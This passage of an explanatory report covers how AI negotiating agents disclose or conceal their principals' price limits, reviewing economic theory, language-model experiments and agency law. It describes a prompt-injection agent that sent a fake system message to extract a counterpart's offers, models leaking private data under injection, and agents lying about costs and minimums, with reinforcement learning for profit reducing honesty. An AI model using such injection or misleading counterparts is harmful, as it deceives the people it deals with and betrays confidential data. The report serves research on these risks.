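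The conditions attached to disclosure matter most when the evidence can be misused. In one of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a country offers to divide a disputed territory with a rival that it believes is probably weak. The rival is strong, so it rejects the small share offered and they go to war. Inspectors could have confirmed the rival's strength, but they would also have learned which of two sites is its weak point, making a sneak attack worthwhile. The rival therefore refuses to admit them, and unravelling fails. With a conditional device, the rival could admit inspectors only if the first country was bound to keep to an agreed division and not to attack the site. A firm that opens its accounts to prove its limit may similarly expose its suppliers or its debts.

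DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted the simulating program from the Prisoner's Dilemma to avoid the fragility of exact matching. Their version checks whether the other side's program would both disclose its private information and act as agreed. Like the original, it skips the check with a small probability so that the simulations end. The programs use a shared random draw to decide when to skip, so the method also works with more than two players. A cheat can still gain slightly, by at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff if the probability of skipping is 1%.

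DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this as an ideal that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions can meet. Even if an agent could prove which code it runs, sharing that code could reveal its private information before the other side has disclosed anything. They suggest keeping this information in a separate module. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a secure box, which would erase its contents if a copy tried to pass on something the other side's device had refused to disclose.

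The parties may still insist on different outcomes and fail to trade, as with conditional commitments in general. Some private information is also hard to verify, because an owner can write a false limit into its agent's instructions.

### Committing to forget

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, propose that the party receiving a secret commit to forgetting it. Two agents could run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. They would compare limits there, report only a price or that there was no deal, and delete everything else. If a buyer revealed a limit of 100, the seller would not remember it the next time they negotiated. However, researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and use of memory. The seller's agent could also exploit the limit before forgetting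 it, so the agents still need a binding rule for setting the price.

Forgetting can also benefit the party that forgets. In one of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a shop sells the same product to the same customer on two days. The customer values the product equally on both days, at an amount equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars. If the shop remembers the first day, it charges 30 and then raises the price to 60 for a customer who bought. Many customers who would otherwise pay 30 on the first day hold back to avoid the higher price, and the shop earns 45 on average over the two days. If it visibly forgets, it charges 50 each day and earns 50 on average. If the product costs nothing to make, forgetting lowers the customer's average gain from 32.50 to 25 and the joint surplus from 77.50 to 75.

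### Committing to a disclosure policy

A party can also decide what it will reveal before it has the information. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced a model of this, called Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. A sender commits to a rule for which message it will send in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message, updates its beliefs and does what is best for itself.

Suppose 30% of a supplier's batches are sound. A buyer gains 1 by accepting a sound batch and loses 1 by accepting a faulty one, while the supplier gains 1 whenever the buyer accepts. Without further information, the buyer rejects every batch. If a laboratory reports truthfully on each batch, the buyer accepts 30% of them and each side gains an average of 0.30 per batch.

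The supplier can do better by committing to a laxer test that passes every sound batch and three-sevenths of the faulty ones. A batch that passes is equally likely to be sound or faulty, so the buyer is just willing to accept it. The supplier's average gain doubles to 0.60 and the buyer's falls to zero, although the buyer knows exactly how the test works. If the supplier could change the results afterwards, it would pass every batch, and the buyer would ignore the test.

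Commitment can help the bicycle buyers in the same way. Suppose a trusted intermediary learns each buyer's limit and follows a published rule. The intermediary sends the message "low" for all buyers whose limit is 60, a third of those at 70, a sixth at 80, a tenth at 90 and two-fifths at 100. A seller who receives this message gains 10 on average at any of the five prices, so it loses nothing by charging 60. With similar messages for the remaining buyers, everyone gets a bicycle. The seller still averages 18, as it did without disclosure, but the buyers now average 12, compared with 8 when some of them proved "at most 70". The buyers could not achieve this result by choosing their own messages, because they would all choose "low".

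The standard model gives only the sender the power to commit. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the receiver a similar power. They point out that the receiver can always ignore the messages, so the sender's rule resembles a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the buyer commits to ignoring any test that passes faulty batches, the supplier does best to adopt an accurate test, and each side gains 0.30. The Nash bargaining solution gives the same result in this example.

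Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the sender's leverage in the standard model comes from proposing first rather than from knowing more. They expect receivers to bargain over the rule if the receivers know what the sender wants and the sender has no way to secure the first move. They also had the language models OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 calculate the outcomes of such games, and report that the answers fit their framework. That tests whether the models can solve the games, not how they would negotiate.

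## What happens when language-model agents disclose

In theory, an agent usually does better to share its priorities than its limit. Experiments with language models only partly support this. Some pairs of agents earn less together when they know more about each other, and some agents get a better price when the other side knows their limit.

In most of these experiments, the researchers write one agent's private figures into the other's prompt. The recipient has no reason to doubt the figures, though it might if they came in a message from its counterpart. These tests show what agents do with information, but not how often they disclose it or whether they do so truthfully.

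### Rankings and exact values

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in three kinds of market. In the main experiments, copies of the same model dealt with each other, each instructed to maximise its own gain. In the first market, two agents swapped goods over up to eight messages, and both could see what each of them owned. The researchers told each agent either nothing about the other's preferences, how the other ranked the goods, or exactly what each unit was worth to the other.

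In one of these markets, with fruit in place of the study's unnamed goods, the first agent owns three crates of apples and one of pears, and the second owns one of apples and three of pears. A crate of apples is worth 45 to the first agent and 95 to the second. A crate of pears is worth 55 to the first and 5 to the second. If they swap three crates of apples for three of pears, the first gains 30 and the second 270, and their total of 300 is the highest possible. But the first agent would rather give one crate of apples for three of pears, because it would then gain 120. The second would gain 80, for a total of 200.

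If the first agent knows only the ranking, it can be sure that an equal swap suits both sides, but not that the second would give up three crates for one. If it knows the exact values, it can work out that the second would still gain from that offer. In this example, the ranking helps the first agent find the best trade for the pair, and the exact values also let it work out how much it can demand from the second.

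The table gives the percentage of the possible gains that four of the models achieved:

| Model | With rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |

Erdogan and colleagues also compared each deal with the best offer either agent made during the negotiation. This distinguishes agents that never find a good trade from those that find one but settle for a worse one. Claude Sonnet 5 made better offers once it had exact values. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 had little room to improve, because they had already achieved about 97% of the possible gains with rankings alone.

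GPT-6 Sol used the extra detail to haggle. In markets where the second agent had more to gain by pushing, the average number of counteroffers that raised the sender's gain but lowered the total rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5%. Such counteroffers don't fully explain the results, because GPT-6 Luna also made more of them when it had exact values, and its total still rose.

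Exact values are more useful when good trades are harder to find. With two kinds of goods, the agents get the maximum by swapping everything each has in abundance. In the study's markets with ten kinds, that swap achieves only 43% to 72% of the maximum, because some of the transfers lower the total. In these markets, exact values improved the best offer for all ten models and the final deal for nine. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with exact values in the simpler markets, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. This test used only 12 markets, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

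Conversation can partly replace disclosure. When Erdogan and colleagues extended negotiations over two goods from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1's result improved by 30.6 percentage points if the agents started with no information about each other's preferences, but by only 2.8 points if they started with exact values.

The agents can also reveal their values to a mediator instead of each other. In a test with four models, a third copy of the model proposed a single trade, aiming for the highest total value, and each agent accepted or refused in private. The mediator came close to the maximum when it had exact values. When it had only rankings, the agents did better by negotiating directly, since they could learn from each other's replies. In direct negotiation over the same goods, all four models did better with rankings than with exact values. A principal may therefore benefit from revealing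 more to a mediator than to a counterpart, provided the mediator aims for the highest total value and doesn't share what it is told.

### When each side knows the other's limit

In the second market, a seller and a buyer haggle over one item. Erdogan and colleagues either told the agents nothing about each other's limit, told them that some price would benefit both, or told them both limits. Every sale in a given market creates the same joint surplus, so the researchers scored how evenly the agents divided it. The score is the product of the two agents' gains (the Nash product) divided by its maximum possible value. The camera negotiation scores 1 at 80 dollars, 0.75 at 70 dollars, and 0 if the agents reach no deal.

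For some models, knowing both limits made agreement more likely, but the agreements were much less even. With four messages, GPT-5.1 agents agreed in 93.3% of negotiations instead of 70%, but the average score of their agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, Grok 4.7 agents agreed in 100% of negotiations instead of 80%, but the score of their agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17, the score of a 96–4 split. Yet the best offers in the Grok negotiations became more balanced, with their score rising from 0.79 to 0.97. Counting impasses as zero, seven of the ten models scored higher with both limits known when they had six messages.

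The agent that opened the bargaining often took most of the surplus. With two messages, the opener makes one offer and the other side accepts or rejects it. GPT-5.1 sellers that opened got 97.3% of the surplus when both sides knew the limits, compared with 68.8% when they knew only that a worthwhile price existed. Sellers that responded got 0.4% when both sides knew the limits and 27.4% when they did not.

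Erdogan and colleagues call this a first-mover advantage, but the opener's power may really come from being the only agent who could make the final offer. Every negotiation allowed an even number of messages, and the last message could only accept or reject. In the six-message negotiations, a GPT-5.1 opener made the last possible offer in 17 of 30 cases when both limits were known, and in 13 of those 17 it asked for more than it had before. When the agents knew only that a worthwhile price existed, it made the last possible offer in only five cases.

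In experiments with people between 1979 and 1982, Alvin Roth and colleagues found that disclosure changes how bargainers divide the gains, and that the effect depends on who receives the information. Among the language models, the direction of the effect varies from one model to another.

The third market is an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. When Claude Opus 5.5 agents knew only the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs, they achieved 94.6% of the possible gains. When they knew all the exact figures, they achieved 64.1%. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. All ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse with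 exact figures.

The auction still matched the right buyers and sellers, but the buyers now bid less than the sellers asked. Suppose a buyer will pay at most 100 and a seller will accept no less than 60. If neither knows the other's limit, the buyer might bid 90 to be safe and the seller might ask 70, and they trade at 80. If both limits are known, the buyer might bid 70, expecting the seller to accept any profit, while the seller asks 90 for the same reason, so they don't trade. As with two clashing commitments, each demand is reasonable only if the other side gives way. Disclosure did the most damage where even the least profitable worthwhile sale offered a large surplus. Where that sale offered only a small surplus, several models completed more sales when given exact figures.

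Negotiations between different models followed a similar pattern. Erdogan and colleagues paired GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3 in all six combinations. When the surplus from a single item was small, knowing both limits raised every pair's score. When the surplus was large, knowing them lowered the scores of the three pairs that included GPT-5.1. In the auctions, exact figures lowered the total for all six combinations, including those with Gemini, which had gained from such figures when playing only against itself. Full disclosure therefore seems to help most when agents struggle to find any good deal, and to do most harm when a deal is easy to find and agents mainly have to settle who gets what.

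Erdogan and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting. Their margins of error account for differences between markets but not for variation in a model's answers to the same prompt.

### What a known limit costs

So far, both sides have learned the same things about each other. But principals usually fear that the other side will learn their limit and reveal nothing in return.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measures the loss from disclosure with SovereignNegotiation-Bench. Its 1,764 scenarios include refunds, medical bills and used goods. A language model may word the counterpart's messages, but a fixed program decides the offers. The program starts with a poor offer and improves it step by step towards a hidden maximum. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the program offers that limit and doesn't move again.

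A simple rule-based agent that kept the limit secret achieved an average surplus of 0.70, on a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best result a faithful agent could reach. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the average fell to 0.00. This drop follows directly from the program's rule, so it isn't evidence that counterparts in general will respond this way. If they do, disclosing the limit could eliminate the agent's surplus.

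Liu then added a sentence revealing the agent's limit to the first message of two small language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, without the models seeing it. In cases where the agent hadn't revealed the limit itself and reached a deal both with and without the sentence, the sentence reduced its surplus by 0.30 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. The models lost less than the rule-based agent because they had bargained less well to begin with. The sentence also reduced the chance of a deal by 18 percentage points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen.

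*Used Car Salesbots?* found the opposite. Two copies of a model haggled over one of ten cheap household goods, such as rice or soap, for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and named a price at the same time. The researchers gave each side either the other's exact price limit or only the range it came from. They ran 80 negotiations per model in each condition.

The table shows the percentage of the surplus that an agent got when it didn't know the other side's limit. It compares cases where the agent's own limit was also secret with cases where the other side knew it:

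| Model | Buyer, limit secret | Buyer, limit known | Seller, limit secret | Seller, limit known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 70 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52 | 69 | 46 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | 66 | 51 | 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 59 | 56 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40 | 58 | 60 | 64 |

In all ten comparisons, agents did better when the other side knew their limit. The researchers suggest that the informed agent conceded towards an ambitious price that the uninformed agent had set. Mistaken beliefs don't explain the result, because the deals favoured the uninformed side by about as much when measured against a fair price calculated from that side's own expectations.

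Nearly all the negotiations ended in a sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply here, because a fixed price, such as $2.10 for rice, would have been acceptable to every buyer and seller.

The two studies differ mainly in the counterpart they use. Liu describes the program as deliberately harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. The loss of 0.3 in that study is therefore close to a worst case for explicit disclosure, whereas the gains in the table come from models with no training in bargaining.

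The rules of the negotiation probably matter too. Liu's program makes an offer and sticks to it, while the agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* could keep adjusting their prices. In the two-message version of Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining test, an informed seller could make a single final offer. All ten models then earned more as sellers when they knew both limits and the buyer knew only its own than when both sides knew only that a worthwhile price existed. When the buyer made the offer instead, nine of the models gained nothing as sellers from the same knowledge. In single-round auctions with four of the models, a side also got a larger share when it alone received exact figures.

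Knowing the other side's limit thus seems most valuable to an agent that can also commit to an offer. A principal can rarely be sure that the other agent can't commit, so keeping its own limit secret is still the safer policy.

### Misleading claims and training for profit

Agents that knew the other side's limit tended to mislead the other side about their own. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, GPT-5.2 read the transcripts and rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helping the other side against one's own interest). A score of 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. Agents that knew the other side's limit averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum about a dollar above its real one, for an item that cost only a few dollars.

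The uninformed agents were mildly credulous, averaging between 2.25 and 2.69 on a similar scale, where 2 means judging claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. The researchers later conclude that the misleading claims weren't convincing enough to move the price. This fits the results better than their earlier explanation that the mixture of deception and trust caused the lopsided prices, because that mixture would have favoured the informed side, which got the worse deals.

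The study also compares each model's honesty with its average gain, and finds that the gains hardly differ between models. This doesn't show that dishonesty is unprofitable, because each model bargained only with itself and nearly always made a deal, so its average share would be about half however honest it was.

A false claim can also prevent a deal that would have benefited both sides. In a transcript from Erdogan and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.40 dollars refused an offer of 25, saying it was below its cost, even though it had correctly worked out a profit of 2.60 in its private reasoning. The buyer, a GPT-5.1 agent with a limit of 26.60, concluded that the cost was probably above 25 and made a last offer of 26. The seller refused that too, and both got nothing.

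Training for profit made such behaviour worse. *Used Car Salesbots?* trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus. One version trained only the buyer, which knew the seller's limit. The buyer's gain rose by 34% or 37% of the surplus, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. So a model can learn to profit from a limit it knows, even if untrained models usually don't.

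Sellers trained the same way raised prices by 35% or 47% of the surplus, and their honesty fell by as much as 0.72. With one method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so on average buyers paid more than the item was worth to them.

In another version, the same model learned both roles by bargaining against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour, although two equally skilled agents might be expected to settle near the midpoint. Fewer negotiations ended in a sale, which lowered the joint surplus by up to 14% of the possible total. In one condition, the seller gained 15% of the available surplus while the buyer lost 22%.

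In the study's example of this joint training, the messages stayed as bland as before, but the prices went beyond what the other side could accept. The judge saw the whole negotiation, so part of the fall in honesty may reflect tougher offers rather than more false statements. When the messages are this bland, a filter that looks only for deceptive wording could miss the harm.

### How limits slip out

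An agent can stay within its principal's limit and still reveal that limit to the other side. Liu tested 17 open-weight models and found that they stated the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Sixteen of them revealed the limit more often than they accepted a deal worse than that limit.

Even Gemma 4 26B, one of the two models that revealed their principal's minimum least, sometimes did so while trying to sound firm. In a billing dispute, an internet provider offered a credit of 140 dollars. The agent asked for 165, then threatened a formal complaint unless the provider agreed to at least 145. The threat disclosed its principal's real minimum, and the provider agreed to exactly that amount.

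The models revealed their limits freely, even when the counterpart didn't ask. Liu's program used several pressure tactics, including false deadlines and requests for private facts, but none raised the disclosure rate more than about three percentage points above the rate with a cooperative counterpart. The models may have disclosed so freely partly because the basic prompt told them never to go beyond the limit but didn't say that it was secret.

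Better instructions reduced disclosure only somewhat. When Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B a checklist of an agent's duties, including confidentiality, the share of negotiations in which it revealed something private fell from 54% to 49%. Much stricter instructions, taken from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, reduced that share to 35%, but also cut the rate of agreement from 59% to 26%. A program that blocked unauthorised deals didn't reduce disclosure, because it didn't check the agent's messages.

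These rates may still be too low, since Liu counted only limits that an agent stated outright, and a counterpart could also estimate a limit from the pattern of an agent's concessions. On the other hand, the test didn't include the largest commercial models, and Liu ran the models with little or no reasoning before each reply.

Some counterparts go further and trick an agent into revealing what it knows. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads so that the model will follow them as if they came from its owner. When the counterpart in Liu's study did this, the models complied in 5% to 57% of cases, for example by revealing a passport number. On average, this was the most damaging of the tactics.

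Injection also did well in a competition run by MIT researchers and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and every agent bargained against every other over a chair, a lease and a job contract. The paper's published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The detailed figures here come from the first version, which covered about 120,000.

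An agent called Inject+Voss sent a fake system message asking its counterpart to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. It promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". When the counterpart later proposed anything worse than it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that. No other agent claimed more value for itself. But its counterparts rated dealing with it among the worst experiences in the competition, which lowered its overall ranking.

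The overall winner, NegoMate, analysed both sides' priorities and set its own limits before each negotiation. Its prompt included safeguards against revealing this analysis to the other side. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for value claimed. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date, but Liu's results show that newer models can still follow injected instructions.

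### Warmth and questions

An agent that wants information can also try to get it by building rapport or asking. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate how strongly each prompt in the competition emphasised warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own gain). Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the lease and job negotiations, which covered several issues, they also earned more and created more joint surplus.

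In MIT Sloan's summary, warm agents consistently did better than cold ones, but their advantage came from avoiding impasse. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than others and no longer created significantly more joint surplus. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they made but reduced the joint surplus.

Dominant agents also asked more direct questions, though the correlation was modest (0.31). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the questions may have helped them learn about the other side and get better terms. Dominant agents also differed in other ways, such as hedging less, which could also have improved their terms.

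An agent called Therapist 2.0 combined both approaches. Its prompt told it to act as a therapist and build rapport above all else, then use everything it had learned from listening to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well for itself, created joint surplus, and left its counterparts satisfied. An agent facing such a counterpart may therefore give away its principal's information without either the agent or the principal noticing any pressure.

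People may react to these styles much as the models did. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents when Vaccaro and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper. The people's ratings of the experience correlated moderately (0.54) with those the AI counterparts gave.

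## What the agent must keep secret and what it must tell

An AI agent can harm its principal by revealing the principal's limit, or harm the other side by inventing a rival offer. By law, a human agent owes its principal loyalty and confidentiality, but owes the other side little more than honesty about facts. Most of these rules are much older than negotiating software, and few courts have had to apply them to it yet.

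### Duties to the principal

In the United States, the usual reference on agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which summarizes the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. It doesn't bind courts, but they often follow it. Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship that arises when two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A fiduciary must put the other person's interests before their own.

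The agent's central duty is loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship (§ 8.01). Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000. The agent can't bill the principal $10,000 and keep the difference. An agent also may not take a benefit from the other side (§ 8.02) or secretly act for it (§ 8.03).

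An agent must also stay within its authority and follow lawful instructions (§ 8.09). Since no instructions cover everything, § 2.02 lets an agent do what is necessary or incidental to the principal's aims, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) gives the example of an assistant who receives five dollars to fetch a coffee and buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the boss's account, probably without authority. It is harder to say whether an agent told to pay "around 80" for a camera may pay 84. In Liu's benchmark, the principal sets a range of offers that the agent may accept only after asking.

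Section 8.05 bars an agent from using or passing on the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. A seller's agent breaks this rule if it tells a buyer "she would take 60" as a favour to the buyer. The wording leaves room for disclosures that serve the principal, such as saying that delivery matters more than the warranty in order to get a better contract.

The rule doesn't fit some of the leaks in Liu's experiments well. The agent that revealed its principal's minimum while threatening an internet provider with a complaint was trying to help its principal. If a human agent did this, it would look more like a breach of the duty of care (§ 8.08) than like disloyalty. Liu counts any statement of the principal's limit as a breach of confidentiality, which is easier to measure but stricter than § 8.05.

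The agent must also keep its principal informed. Section 8.11 requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that matter to the agent's work, unless this would violate a superior duty to someone else. Section 2020 of the California Civil Code requires "ordinary diligence" in keeping the principal informed. In *Meerdink v. Krieger*, a case about real estate agents, the court described a duty to disclose fully, fairly and promptly anything that might be material to the transaction. So if a buyer tells the seller's agent that he would pay 100 for the camera, the agent must normally pass this on to the seller, even if the buyer adds "between you and me".

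These duties conflict when one agent serves both sides. Under § 8.06, such an agent must tell each principal whatever would reasonably affect that principal's judgment. If the agent knows that the seller would accept 60 and the buyer would pay 100, it seems that it must tell each side the other's limit, unless the principals have said they don't wish to know. An AI mediator that collects both sides' values and proposes a trade would need such a waiver if a court treated it as an agent of each.

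A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but the agent must first disclose the material facts, and the consent must concern a specific act or a type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. DeMott (2015), who was the Restatement's reporter, or principal drafter, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* that the law deliberately makes these duties hard to sign away.

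This matters when the company that supplies an AI agent has interests of its own. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

The company might reply that it was never the user's agent. DeMott discusses a lawsuit against Priceline, which invited customers to bid for hotel rooms and accepted a bid only when it could get the room for less. It kept the difference without telling them. The customers argued that Priceline had acted as their travel agent and owed them loyalty. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2013 because the facts they alleged didn't establish an agency relationship.

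Agency law also limits how firmly a principal can commit itself by sending an agent. Under § 3.10, the principal can revoke the agent's authority even after agreeing not to, with exceptions such as a power that secures a debt. DeMott adds that an agent must interpret its instructions in light of what the principal wants now. A buyer who tells its agent to refuse anything above 70 can lawfully tell it an hour later to pay 80. Schelling's board of directors was committed to its instructions only because it couldn't meet to change them.

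### Duties to the other side

A buyer's agent has no general duty to reveal what its principal would pay. The American Bar Association (ABA) takes the same view in its guidelines for lawyers who negotiate settlements. According to the New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Examining ABA Guidelines on Settlement Negotiations*, lawyers needn't volunteer facts to anyone but their clients, with some exceptions.

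American tort law makes several exceptions to the rule that a negotiator may stay silent. One covers half-truths, so a seller who says "I had the shutter replaced last year" has misled the buyer if it has since broken again. A negotiator must also correct an earlier statement on discovering that it is no longer true, and must disclose more to someone who is entitled to trust them, such as a business partner. They must also disclose facts so basic that the other side can reasonably expect to hear them. *Office of the General Counsel* cites disciplinary cases showing that a lawyer can't settle a claim without revealing that the client has died. These exceptions rarely require a negotiator to reveal a reservation price, because no negotiator expects the other side to volunteer one.

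Someone commits fraud by knowingly making a false statement of material fact to induce another person to act on it, if that person justifiably relies on it and suffers a loss. Rule 4.1 of the ABA's Model Rules, which states adapt for their own lawyers, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. According to UT Law CLE, a lawyer can breach the ethics rules even if the other side didn't rely on the lie. Rule 4.1 doesn't apply to an AI agent or to the consumer who uses one, but the commentary on it is a detailed guide to how far a negotiator may bluff.

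An agent may sometimes conceal that it has a principal. A collector who wants a rare camera might send a friend to buy it so that the seller doesn't raise the price. Under the Restatement, an undisclosed principal normally becomes a party to the contract, and so does the agent (§ 6.03). But if the friend falsely denies acting for anyone, and the friend or the collector has notice that the seller would refuse to deal with the collector, the seller can cancel the contract. With an AI agent, the seller may know that it is dealing with software but not whose software it is. Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has neglected this problem, which matters because a seller needs to know who the principal is before deciding whether to do business. A seller dealing with an AI agent also loses the protection of having a second party to sue.

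An agent that claims authority it lacks is normally liable to the person it misled, as Singapore Law Watch explains. The principal may be bound too. Under § 2.03, an agent has apparent authority if the principal's own conduct leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A limit the other side doesn't know about doesn't remove that authority. If a firm puts an AI agent on its purchasing site with a private instruction to pay no more than 70, and the agent agrees to pay 80, the firm may owe 80.

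Showing the seller the cap helps the buyer bargain and also protects it legally, because the seller can no longer claim to have believed that the agent could pay more. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, describes a European version. Under the EU's revised rules on digital identity, a user's electronic wallet could hold an attestation that "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y". A merchant could verify the attestation, and it would limit what Y can owe.

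### Promises and bluffs

A statement about what the speaker intends can be true or false when it is made, unlike a statement about the future. The leading English case is *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). The directors of a company borrowed money from the public, saying that they would use it to improve the buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop the business. They actually wanted it to pay pressing debts. The Court of Appeal held them liable for deceit. Lord Justice Bowen said that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", though it is harder to prove.

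American courts call it promissory fraud when someone makes a promise they don't intend to keep, and California's Civil Code includes such promises in its definition of deceit. A broken promise alone doesn't prove fraud, because the speaker may have meant it and then changed course. Suppose a buyer's agent writes "we will move to your ordering platform in March", and the supplier spends money preparing. If the buyer never meant to move, it lied. If it did mean to move but decided in February to stay put, it may have broken a contract, but it didn't lie.

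A court usually has to infer a person's original intention from their later behaviour. An AI agent may leave a written plan, as the agents in Shi and colleagues' July 2026 experiment did. In a real negotiation, a log showing that the agent planned to break a promise when it made it could be damaging evidence.

Lawyers' rules seem to point the other way. Comment 2 to Rule 4.1 says that, under accepted conventions, negotiators don't ordinarily treat estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. Todd, writing for the District of Columbia Bar, says the rule "permits a degree of guile". *Ethics Question of the Month July 2020* (Texas Center for Legal Ethics, 2020) quotes Comment 1 to the Texas version, which describes such supposed intentions as negotiating positions.

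The two approaches are easier to reconcile if we consider who would rely on the statement. A supplier told "we will move in March" may sensibly start work, but a seller told "I will not pay more than 70" knows that buyers routinely say this and then pay more. The exemption thus covers roughly what economists would call cheap talk between parties with opposed interests, but not promises about what a party will do under the deal. Comment 2 also isn't a defence to every claim of fraud, since it only interprets a rule of professional conduct and uses the word "ordinarily".

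### Four answers from a buyer

Suppose the camera buyer would pay up to 100 dollars and has authorised its agent to do so. The seller would accept as little as 60 and asks how high the buyer can go.

The agent might answer "I will not go above 70". This is a statement about an acceptable price, so comment 2 would normally protect a lawyer who made it. The law firm Stinson considers a similar case in which a lawyer says that $12 a share is "all I will offer" although the client has authorised $15. Stinson reads comment 2 as implying that everyone in a negotiation expects nobody to rely on such statements.

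"I cannot go above 70" is riskier, because it can mean that the agent lacks authority or that its software blocks a higher payment, and here both claims would be false. The ABA's ethics committee made a similar distinction in Formal Opinion 06-439. If a client's board has authorised a higher figure, the lawyer may say that the client doesn't wish to settle for more than $50, but not that the board has formally rejected anything above that. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* interprets that opinion and an earlier one, 93-370, as treating both a lawyer's settlement authority and a client's real bottom line as material facts, which would make even "my client's limit is 70" improper. However, the earlier opinion concerned what lawyers may tell a judge, so it is weaker support for a strict rule between negotiators.

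An agent that truthfully cites a spending cap can still mislead the seller if the buyer can lift the cap. Suppose the payment system blocks anything above 70, but the buyer is watching the conversation and ready to raise the cap with one tap. If the agent says "I cannot go above 70", that is literally true, but the seller could reasonably take it to mean that no higher price is available. A court might treat the statement as a half-truth.

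"I have another offer at 65" is the clearest case. If no other seller has offered a camera at that price, the agent has invented a fact that could easily change what this seller accepts. According to the State Bar of Arizona, the ABA committee divided negotiating statements into claims about a client's settlement goals, exaggerations of the strength of a case, and statements of fact, such as what an alternative settlement method would cost. A claim about a rival offer is a statement of fact. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a tenant agreed to a higher rent because the landlord claimed to have an offer from someone else. Massachusetts's highest court allowed the tenant to sue for deceit.

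Language models can also misstate facts when they negotiate. The Claude Sonnet 5 seller that refused a profitable offer as below its cost made a false claim about a fact, rather than just overstating the price it wanted. The buyer relied on that claim when it worked out its next offer, but it would have trouble proving how much it lost because no sale followed.

The agent can also say nothing about its limit. This is lawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and it doesn't betray the principal. As Oregon Realtors puts it, confidentiality doesn't require an agent to be dishonest. An agent can reply "I don't discuss my client's limit". Preferably, it gives this reply whether the limit is high or low, because if it refuses only when the limit is high, the seller can infer from the refusal that the limit is high, as in an unravelling market.

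These rules also affect what a seller can believe. A buyer who invents a rival offer risks a lawsuit, so an honest buyer can stand out by citing a real one. A buyer who says "I will not go above 70" runs no such risk if it is false, so the seller learns little from it. But the penalty for inventing an offer works only if the seller can discover the lie and find someone to hold responsible.

### Whether software can be an agent

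The common law doesn't treat an AI agent as a legal agent. The Restatement's commentary to § 1.04 describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. The definition in § 1.01 requires the agent to agree to act for the principal, and § 3.05 refers to a "person" whom the principal empowers. DeMott treats fiduciary duty, control by the principal and the power to represent the principal as essential to agency.

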